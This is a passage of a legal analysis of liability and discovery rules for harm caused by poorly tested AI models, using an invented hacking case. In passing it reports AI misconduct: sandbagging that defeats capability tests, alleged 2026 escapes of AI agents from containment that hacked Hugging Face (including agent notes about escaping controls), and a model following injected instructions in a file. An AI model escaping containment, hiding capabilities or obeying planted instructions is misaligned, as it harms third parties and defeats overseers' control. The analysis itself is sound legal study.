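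The Directive's rules on proof contain nothing like risk-sharing, because a claimant wins if they prove, or trigger a presumption of, every element and otherwise loses. "Risk-sharing" could describe several alternatives, such as awarding compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the defect caused the harm. If the woman's losses were £100,000 and the court found a 40% chance that proper safeguards would have prevented them, she would get nothing on the ordinary balance of probabilities but £40,000 under a proportional rule. At 60%, she would ordinarily recover the full £100,000, and a proportional rule would reduce this to £60,000 unless it applied only to claimants who would otherwise lose.

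The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate. If the woman lived in Leeds, her claim over a model released in January 2027 would begin under the 1987 Act, and the Developer could argue that the Act does not cover software supplied online. A later statute would help her only if Parliament applied it to products already on the market.

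### The AI LEAD Act and a similar state bill

In the United States, Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (US Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers and would define AI systems as products. For claims under the bill, this definition would settle the preliminary question of whether an AI system is a product. Duffourc notes that American courts disagree about which digital technologies count as products, and that they have classified the same gambling app differently in different states.

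The claimant would have to prove her case "by a preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary American standard. She could do so in several ways, such as by showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the product's design. She could also show that the product was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", in which case the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

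The word "misused" in the American bill would help the woman. Under the Directive, the Developer can argue that reasonably foreseeable use means lawful use, but the bill has no such restriction. The Developer's own threshold for hacking suggests that it foresaw the misuse.

She would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk, and that not using it made the product unsafe. The safeguards the Developer had planned for higher-scoring models are an obvious candidate for this alternative. If the Developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable", she would not need to propose an alternative.

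The bill would help claimants with proof mainly by letting a court infer that a defect caused the harm, "without proof of a specific defect". The court could do so if a defect in the product is the usual cause of such incidents and if other causes do not fully explain this one. Because the bill uses the word "may", this is a permissible inference, and the claimant keeps the burden of persuasion.

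The woman would probably not meet the first condition. Intruders use many tools and methods, so a break-in does not ordinarily point to a defective AI model. The inference is stronger for the customer whose model enters a neighbour's network while tidying her photo library, because nobody asked for the intrusion and it would be hard to explain without a defect.

A separate provision goes further than an inference. A product that breaches an applicable safety statute or regulation "shall be deemed defective" with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce, so the Developer could not avoid the finding by proving that its model was safe anyway. Bexis (2025), a critical commentator on a drug and medical device law blog, points out that this is tougher than the EU rule, under which a court only presumes a defect.

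However, the provision applies when the *product* fails to comply, so relying on a breach of a duty to test would raise the same objection as under the Directive. Compliance would not fully protect the Developer, because a court could consider it and still find a defect.

The bill has no disclosure rule, so she would have to use ordinary American discovery to get the test records. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so it could still help her if Congress passed it after the break-in.

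The current version of the AI LEAD Act looks unlikely to become law. PolicySoup's undated bill-tracker entry, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, though a member could reintroduce the same text.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would override only conflicting state laws and would let states give stronger protection in line with its principles. In February 2026, State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). It would allow claims against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. The woman in the invented case would bring the design claim, arguing that the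 model's safeguards were too weak for its hacking ability. A warning would hardly have protected her, since she never used the model.

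## Res ipsa loquitur and other American rules that let a court infer fault or defect

The AI LEAD Act is still a bill, so a claimant in an American court has to rely on older rules, most of them made by judges. In a negligence claim, the woman could invoke res ipsa loquitur, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. In a product liability claim, she could ask the jury to infer a defect from a malfunction. In California, she could also try to make the Developer justify its design.

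### From a falling barrel to the modern rule

Res ipsa loquitur dates from *Byrne v. Boadle*, decided in 1863. A barrel of flour fell from a window of a dealer's shop in Liverpool and struck a man walking past. Witnesses saw it fall, but nobody could say why, and the trial judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence of negligence. Chief Baron Pollock ruled for the injured man and thought it "preposterous" to make him call witnesses from the warehouse. Pollock reasoned that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, so its fall was enough evidence, and the dealer had to prove any facts that pointed the other way.

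American courts developed this into a rule with three conditions, which Chief Justice Gibson, in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), set out for California:

1. The accident is of a kind that ordinarily does not happen unless someone is negligent.
2. Something within the defendant's exclusive control caused it.
3. The claimant's own voluntary conduct did not contribute to it.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise American law, uses a simpler test in section 17 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts. A jury may infer negligence if the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of actors is negligent, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. Exclusive control is no longer required, though it can still help to identify the defendant as the one responsible.

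Most states treat res ipsa loquitur as a permissible inference, so the claimant keeps the burden of persuasion. Some courts have gone further. *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), a history of the barrel case, cites a 1929 remark that certain courts had, "perhaps unguardedly", moved the burden of proof to the defendant.

California's rule lies between the two. *Evidence Code section 646* (1970) makes res ipsa loquitur a presumption affecting the burden of production. Like a presumption in Michigan, it binds the jury only until the Developer offers evidence that could support a finding that the Developer was careful or that any carelessness did not cause the injury. After that, under *Evidence Code section 604* (1965), the jury may still draw any appropriate inference from the same facts.

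The Developer could probably end the presumption with testimony from its head of testing about why the company chose its method, but the woman would still benefit from the inference. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417* (2025), a model jury instruction, allows a jury to infer negligence, causation or both from proof of the three conditions. But she wins only if the jury, after weighing all the evidence, finds both more likely than not.

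### When a missed danger suggests a careless test

Jurors can judge from common sense whether barrels fall without negligence, but they have no such experience of capability tests. Wilkinson, writing for California lawyers, notes that a court may also consider expert testimony on whether an accident usually involves negligence. In an elicitation dispute, the expert would need to know how often careful and careless tests each miss a dangerous ability.

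Take 100 models that all have a dangerous ability, and suppose that 20 of their developers test carelessly. Careless testing misses the ability half the time, which produces 10 misses. If careful testing misses it 5% of the time, the other 80 developers add 4 misses. The probability that a miss came from a careless test is then

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%.

If careful testing misses the ability 30% of the time, the careful developers add 24 misses, and the probability falls to

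0.10 / (0.10 + 0.24) = 0.10 / 0.34 ≈ 29%.

Careless developers miss the same share of dangerous abilities in both examples. With these numbers, a miss makes carelessness more likely than not only if careful testing misses fewer than 12.5% of dangerous abilities. The result also depends on the share of developers who are careless. If half of all developers tested carelessly, the probability of carelessness after a miss would be 62.5% even if careful testing missed 30% of dangerous abilities.

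These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find, because a miss is discovered only if someone later tests the model better or uses it to do harm. The doctrine therefore depends on how reliable good elicitation is, which varies with the model and the task. Sandbagging, for example, would make even careful testers miss more, especially on open-ended research tasks.

The hacking test in the invented case is a favourable example for the woman. Suppose the model's true score with ten attempts per task is 54%, and the Developer's 40% threshold assumes ten attempts. A careful ten-attempt test of 50 tasks would score 40% or lower only about 3% of the time. A single-attempt test would almost always score that low, because the model solves only about 8% of tasks in one attempt. If 20 of 100 developers made a single attempt per task and the other 80 made ten, about 20 careless tests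 and 2.4 careful ones would miss the threshold, so about 89% of the misses would come from careless tests.

That result assumes that a careful developer allows ten attempts, which the parties dispute. If the Developer has already disclosed that it allowed one attempt per task, the woman doesn't need to infer what it did. The jury has to decide whether allowing only one attempt was careless, and on that question published guidance and the low cost of more attempts would help her more than any inference. Res ipsa loquitur is more useful against a developer that publishes a score without disclosing how it produced the score.

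### *Ybarra* and evidence that only the defendant has

In 1939, Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the arm later became partly paralysed. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of several doctors and nurses had injured him, or how. The trial court dismissed his claim, but the California Supreme Court revived it. Chief Justice Gibson held that everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have injured him, could be required to explain their conduct, which he called a "burden of initial explanation".

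Gibson relied partly on the fact that the main evidence in such cases is "practically accessible" to the defendant but not to the injured person. The same is true of the Developer's test logs. The woman could argue that the Developer should have to explain the 8% score because only it knows how it tested its model.

The decision is a weaker precedent than this suggests. Gibson limited the holding to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious during medical treatment, and left open how far the reasoning might extend. The inference of negligence also rested on the nature of the injury, not only on the defendants' knowledge. Ybarra was injured in a healthy part of his body, away from the operation, which does not ordinarily happen without negligence. The woman would need an expert to show something comparable about the test. American claimants can also use discovery to get a company's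 records, which weakens the case for an inference based on secrecy alone.

If the criminal had accounts with three AI companies and nobody could tell which model had carried out the break-in, the woman could cite the decision, sue all three and ask each to explain its conduct. She would probably fail, because Ybarra had been in the care of the people he sued, and each of them owed him a duty while he was there. The three companies had never dealt with her, and two of them may have had nothing to do with the break-in.

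### The objection that a criminal controlled the model

Res ipsa loquitur concerns the accident that caused the harm, which here was a break-in. Break-ins often happen without any negligence by an AI developer, so the woman would have to describe the event more narrowly, as the release of a model that could hack into home networks but lacked adequate safeguards. A court might reject that description because the release alone did not injure her.

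The Developer would add that the criminal was the one controlling the model. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects defendants in AI cases to emphasise their lack of control and any human decisions that came between the system and the injury.

*Ybarra* partly answers this, because Gibson noted that the test had become the *right* to control rather than actual control. He cited cases about bottles that burst after delivery to a shop. The bottler was still responsible under the doctrine if the claimant showed that the bottle's condition had not changed since it left the bottler's possession. If the Developer runs the model on its own servers, the woman's argument on control is stronger than the bottle claimants' was, since the Developer can refuse a request or close an account at any time. If the criminal downloaded and fine-tuned the model, its condition has changed and the comparison probably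 fails.

Even if nobody changed the model, the comparison is limited because the criminal used the model as a tool, while the shopkeeper only handled the bottle. The Judicial Council of California cites a decision explaining that control matters because it links the defendant to negligence that probably caused the accident. A deliberate crime weakens that link even if the Developer could have cut off the criminal's access.

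The woman's better reply is that the Developer alone controlled the testing and the choice of safeguards. That could satisfy the control condition for the first step in her case, which is that the testing was weak. She would still have to persuade the jury that stronger safeguards would have stopped this criminal. California allows a jury to infer causation, but other models and hacking tools are an obvious alternative explanation for the break-in.

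The Developer could also argue that she contributed to the break-in, for example if she had published her router password. She has to show only that her conduct was not a contributing factor, not that she did nothing at all.

The control objection would largely disappear if no outsider had directed the model. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's supposedly protected environments in July 2026 and hacked a third party's online platform. They also cite reports that several AI companies were investigating thousands of other attacks and losses of control. The groups want a court order against unfair business practices by five AI companies, not compensation. But if a platform's owner sued for damage of this kind, the developer could not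 argue that a criminal had used the model to cause it.

The owner would still have to show that such escapes do not ordinarily happen without negligence. A large number of alleged escapes across the industry could strengthen the inference of negligence if it means that many companies are careless, or weaken it if even careful companies cannot reliably contain their agents. Unreliable elicitation weakens the inference in the same way.

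### Casey's case for inference, and the critics

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) makes the best-known argument for applying the doctrine to automated systems. Casey argues that a claimant can prove fault with circumstantial evidence, without identifying a faulty line of code, and that modern machines record their accidents in unusual detail. The paper was responding to the many legal scholars who had doubted that negligence and design defect law could handle such systems, on the grounds that nobody could find the fault among millions of lines of software.

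Casey's main example is a 2017 collision in San Francisco. A self-driving car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at twelve miles per hour, turned back, and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police report blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that records from such a car can help a court decide who was at fault without examining how every part of its software works.

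Casey also sees inference as an alternative to replacing ordinary liability rules. Some of the scholars he responds to wanted strict liability for the makers of automated vehicles. Gibson had made a related point in *Ybarra*, warning that without res ipsa loquitur, courts would have to impose liability regardless of negligence to avoid gross injustice to unconscious patients.

His definition of a robot includes software that behaves intelligently, so the argument formally covers AI models, but it fits an elicitation dispute less well than a traffic accident. A car's records show what it did in the seconds before a crash, and a court can compare that with careful driving. A transcript of the break-in would show what the model did for the criminal, but not how well the Developer had tested it months earlier. The test logs could show that, but an outsider is unlikely to have them before suing.

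*Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning*, an article about medical AI in the Journal of European Tort Law, accepts that res ipsa loquitur could spare claimants some difficult comparisons between AI errors and human performance. But it describes the doctrine as mainly an "instrument of discretion", which may prolong legal uncertainty and leave some claimants without a remedy. This is a serious problem for the woman, because a permissible inference would allow two juries to hear the same expert evidence about missed abilities and draw opposite conclusions.

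Raqda (2025), in the undergraduate thesis on American law *Bridging the causation gap*, views the doctrine more favourably and would shift the burden if the claimant cannot get critical evidence. Raqda considers it suitable for unintentional harm caused by badly specified goals, a model that is not robust, or unrepresentative training data. These categories do not include harm caused by a capable model that does what a criminal asks.

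### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

Res ipsa loquitur is a rule of negligence law, so the woman can use it whether or not the model is a product. The rules that let a court infer a defect, or that make a manufacturer justify its design, apply only to products, and it is unsettled in American law whether AI software is one.

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). A mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's death and sued its maker and Google. Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, allowed the product liability claims that concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The mother alleged, for example, that the app failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component maker, based on allegations that Google had helped integrate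 its models into the app.

On this reasoning, the woman should focus on the Developer's missing safeguards. If the model only gave instructions to the criminal, the Developer could argue that her complaint was really about ideas. The component ruling would help her if the criminal had used another company's app built on the Developer's model and the Developer had taken a substantial part in integrating the two.

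*Garcia* is persuasive but limited authority. The judge decided only that the claims could proceed, not that the app was defective. The court refused to certify an appeal, according to National Law Review, and the parties later settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless describes the case as evidence that courts are extending an analysis of a system's functions and design that they first applied to social media.

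Several rulings in 2026 let cases proceed without resolving the question. In February, Judge Murphy (2026) coordinated at least nine California lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Despite its title, the order concerned case management. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling concerned the overlap with state court proceedings.

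The coordinated California cases are fairly close to an elicitation dispute. According to National Law Review, the claimants allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. But the alleged danger is the chatbot's effect on vulnerable users, not a capability that the tests failed to bring out.

OpenAI faces lawsuits in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In an earlier motion, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

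The Developer would make similar arguments. The woman could answer that the model in her case carried out an intrusion rather than supplying facts. She could add that the Developer did not need to know about this criminal, since its hacking threshold shows that it expected criminals to try. American courts often hold that a crime does not break the chain of causation if it was the danger that a precaution was meant to prevent.

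Some claimants prefer to call AI a service. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiff treats OpenAI as a service provider with a professional's duties. If courts adopted that view of the Developer's model, the woman would have to rely on negligence.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

The malfunction doctrine is the product liability counterpart of res ipsa loquitur. Section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability allows a jury to infer that a product was defective when sold or distributed, without proof of what the defect was. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not be due solely to other causes. The AI LEAD Act's inference closely follows this section and has the same two conditions.

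A 2013 decision about Toyota cars shows how such an inference can work for software. A 2005 Camry driven by Ida St. John accelerated and crashed in Georgia. Her side blamed the electronic throttle, and Toyota blamed the driver. Her side's experts could not identify a precise software fault that had caused the acceleration. Judge James Selna, in a federal court in California, still allowed the design claim to go to a jury because there was evidence that the system could fail and that the car had kept accelerating while she braked.

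The ruling would help a claimant who could not explain why a model had acted as it did. In the example of the customer whose model enters a neighbour's network while tidying her photos, the neighbour could use the transcript to show that the customer's instructions were harmless, and would not have to find the part of the training that caused the intrusion. The Developer might blame something else, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file the model had read. That would not necessarily defeat the inference, because a jury could find that the model obeyed the instruction partly because of a defect.

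The woman's case fits neither this doctrine nor the EU rule on obvious malfunctions well, for much the same reason. St. John's side said the car had not followed its driver's commands, whereas the model did what the criminal wanted. Liability under the doctrine also does not depend on testing. A developer could test thoroughly and still be liable for a malfunction, so the 8% score would matter only as background.

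### When a Californian manufacturer must justify its design

California has a more promising rule for the woman, which Justice Tobriner set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader when its load of lumber appeared to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber injured him. He argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts, and outriggers (extendable arms that steady the machine). The jury found for the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test for a defect.

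The court held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, the claimant must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

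The consumer expectations test suits accidents that ordinary people can judge. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the claimants in *Raine*, one of the coordinated Californian cases, rely on the expectations of an ordinary customer. The test is less helpful for a break-in, since few people have a clear idea of how much hacking a safe model should be able to do. As Tobriner acknowledged, consumers often do not know how safe a product could be.

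The risk-benefit test avoids that problem and shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. Tobriner's reason was that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". If the evidence about the Developer's safeguards were evenly balanced, the Developer would lose on that point. California is unusual in shifting this burden. Under the AI LEAD Act, the woman would normally have to prove a reasonable alternative design herself.

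A jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. The Developer would find it hard to claim that stronger safeguards were not feasible, because it planned to use them above 40%. It could argue instead that they would have blocked legitimate security work, much as Barker's opponents argued that seat belts would have stopped an operator from escaping quickly.

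As under the Directive, the Developer could not win by proving that it had tested carefully or followed industry practice. The jury judges the product with hindsight, so it could consider the outsiders' 54% even if nobody knew that figure in January 2027. A weak test would still be useful evidence of why the Developer had left the safeguards out.

But the burden of justifying the design does not shift to the Developer until she makes a prima facie case on causation, meaning enough evidence for a jury to find in her favour. She would need evidence that the criminal used this model and that its weak safeguards made a difference, such as account records or an expert's demonstration that the planned safeguards would have blocked the same requests.

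## American discovery orders and sanctions for missing test records

The woman needs the Developer's account records to link its model to the break-in, and its test logs to explain the 8%. In an American lawsuit she gets them through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Article 9 of the Directive requires a claimant to ask the judge for an order, but an American claimant sends her requests directly to the Developer and involves the judge only if it refuses.

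### Getting past a motion to dismiss

The Developer will probably begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a federal complaint must state facts that, if true, make the claim plausible. One of its concerns in *Twombly* was that the cost of discovery can push a defendant into settling a weak case. Federal judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss, so the woman may have to state a plausible case before she sees any logs.

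This can defeat a claimant whose case depends on what happened inside another company. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* describes how xAI lost a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. Even after amending its complaint once, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, and the judge did not let it amend again. By contrast, a group of YouTube creators got past this stage against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed them and circumvented some of YouTube's technical protections.

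It is therefore safer for the woman to allege what the model could do, which outsiders measured, than what the Developer's staff knew about it. Some federal appeals courts also let a claimant allege facts "on information and belief" when only the defendant has the evidence, if the facts she does know make the allegation plausible. She could use this to allege that the Developer allowed one attempt per task. She would still need some fact that connects the criminal to this model.

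State courts have their own discovery rules. In California, a claimant can usually request documents ten days after serving the lawsuit, even if the court has not yet ruled on whether the case is strong enough to proceed.

### What the woman can ask for

Federal Rule 26 allows discovery of anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The woman has none of the logs, so the access factor favours her. Her request is also small if she limits it to the 50 tasks and related runs, but she would struggle to justify asking for every hacking test the company has ever run.

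Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 covers documents, electronic data and objects in the Developer's "possession, custody, or control". The Developer normally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects to a request, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. This statement is useful to a requesting party who suspects that the Developer abandoned some test runs.

Rule 34 does not require a company to write a new explanation of its test, but she can send written questions under Rule 33. She can also use Rule 30(b)(6) to make the company choose and prepare a witness to testify about what the company knows. Her lawyer could then ask the witness how many attempts the 40% threshold assumed. She can subpoena any records an outside evaluator holds under Rule 45.

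Rule 34 also allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the items it covers. The woman could cite those words in asking that an expert run the stored January 2027 model with ten attempts per task. As in Germany, the judge could restrict the test to the Developer's own computers.

### Trade secrets, source code and legal advice

Trade secrets can be discovered, but Rule 26(c) lets the judge issue a protective order that limits who sees them. The strictest level of protection usually allows access only to the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts. In patent cases, parties often keep source code on an offline computer in a locked room, where the expert can read it and print a limited number of pages. The same arrangement would suit the Developer's harness and any transcripts that contain working attacks.

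Evidence can still go missing during such a review. Lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. They recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. An expert who reviews the Developer's logs should therefore keep a separate copy of any notes and results, as far as the protective order allows.

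In America, legal privilege also covers advice from a company's own lawyers. A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so the Developer cannot keep its test scores secret by emailing them to a lawyer. The results of its tests before release are ordinary business records. But the woman might never see the score from a retest that the Developer's lawyers commissioned after the break-in, unless the Developer relied on it.

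### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The newspapers' case also produced the best-known American order for AI records. The newspapers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case.

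On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected users' privacy enough, and held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive option. The copyright case was still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

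In an elicitation dispute, the Developer might similarly offer only the transcripts it considers relevant, such as the successful intrusions. The woman could reply by citing Wang's order, because nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures. The Developer would point out that a dispute between major companies justifies more expense than one person's injury claim. But she wants only a few hundred or a few thousand transcripts, and test transcripts contain far less private material than the public's conversations.

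### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Discovery depends on the defendant giving an accurate account of what it has. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, was reaching for a dropped phone.

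Tesla maintained that it did not have key data from the crash. The claimants' experts then examined the car's Autopilot computer and found that it had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision and deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the data on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of its share of the $129 million in compensation (about $43 million) and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The claimants also had evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury.

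They could check Tesla's account because the car's computer had survived. If the Developer runs its model on its own servers, the woman has nothing comparable, although if the police seized the criminal's computer, it may contain copies of some sessions. Her lawyer could request the Developer's records of computing use to check whether it had disclosed every test. If those records showed enough computing for 500 runs and the Developer had produced 50 transcripts, it would have to explain the difference.

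### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco Superior Court.

| Claimant | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main claims | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | 29 September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on breach of California's anti-hacking law | Court order against unauthorised access |
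| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court order, including a halt to further development |
| State of California | 16 November | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading statements about testing | Court order, surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation |

Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's case. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

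Florida was already suing OpenAI when the intrusion happened. On 28 September it asked a state court for immediate restrictions on ChatGPT, citing agents that had hacked into other organisations' servers (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) covers the November suit against the five companies.

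Before suing OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company about incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company argues that the lawsuit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

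Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions requests for information from the AI Office and a report that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents. None of the coverage describes a court order for OpenAI's test records. LASST could still write a detailed complaint because OpenAI and METR had published reports on the intrusion in August, whereas the woman has no such account of the Developer's test.

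The claimants in these disputes allege that OpenAI knew its models could hack and failed to contain them, so the disputes are not about elicitation. LASST complains that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters "intended to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". Removing those filters is often part of good elicitation, so the Developer could argue that more thorough testing would have exposed it to a different lawsuit. But that risk is a better reason to improve containment than to limit testing to a single attempt per task.

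### When a developer must start keeping evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal court, the duty normally begins when the party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. The party must then stop routine deletion of relevant records, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the duty to preserve records probably began in July 2026, when OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into another company. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve all records of the breach, specifically including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls. After such a letter, a company can hardly claim it did not expect litigation.

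The Developer's duty to preserve evidence for the woman is likely to begin later, since the Developer may not know that she exists. A letter from her lawyer would trigger the duty. A police request about the criminal's account might trigger it earlier, especially if the request described her injury. The outsiders' 54% figure alone probably would not, because knowing in general that someone might misuse a model is not the same as expecting a particular lawsuit. If the Developer breaks a statute that requires it to keep test records, it does not necessarily breach its duty to preserve evidence for her. The committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost data made this point in its 2015 notes.

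A judge can also order a party to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The woman should ask for a similar order early if the Developer deletes transcripts on a short schedule or plans to retire the January 2027 model.

### Deleted transcripts

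Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic data in federal court. It applies only if a party should have kept the data for the lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. The sanctions a judge may impose depend on the party's intent.

If the loss was careless and harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge could let the woman tell the jury about the deletion, or stop the Developer from describing what the missing transcripts contained. The judge may impose harsher penalties only if the Developer acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"; even gross negligence is not enough. The judge may then presume that the transcripts were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the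 Developer.

Suppose the Developer deletes transcripts 90 days after each test. If the transcripts disappeared in March 2027 and the break-in happened in June, the woman probably has no claim to a sanction. If her lawyer wrote in July, the Developer then had a duty to stop the automatic deletion, and if it continued until September, the judge could order measures to cure the harm. If an engineer read the lawyer's letter and then deleted only the runs with ten attempts, the judge could infer an intent to deprive her of them.

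The Developer might reply that an expert can replace the lost evidence by rerunning the test on a stored copy of the model. A rerun could measure the model's ability, but it could not recover the scores that staff saw before release, which matter in negligence because they show what the Developer knew. If the Developer has also deleted the model, the woman has a much stronger argument that nothing can replace the transcripts.

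### Disobeying a discovery order

If the transcripts still exist and the Developer refuses to produce them, the woman can ask the judge to order it to do so. If it disobeys the order, Rule 37(b) applies. The judge may:

- treat specified facts as proved
- bar the Developer from supporting a defence or using certain evidence
- strike out part of its case, or enter judgment against it
- hold it in contempt.

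The Developer must normally pay the expenses that its disobedience caused as well, unless it had a substantial justification.

The first option could help the woman most, because the judge could treat it as proved that a proper test would have put the model above 40%. That establishes much more than a permissible inference. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a sanction that treated insurers' business contacts as established after the insurers repeatedly failed to produce records about them. The Court required a sanction to be just and to relate to the claim at issue in the discovery order. Withheld account records might therefore justify a finding that the criminal used this model, but withheld test logs normally would not.

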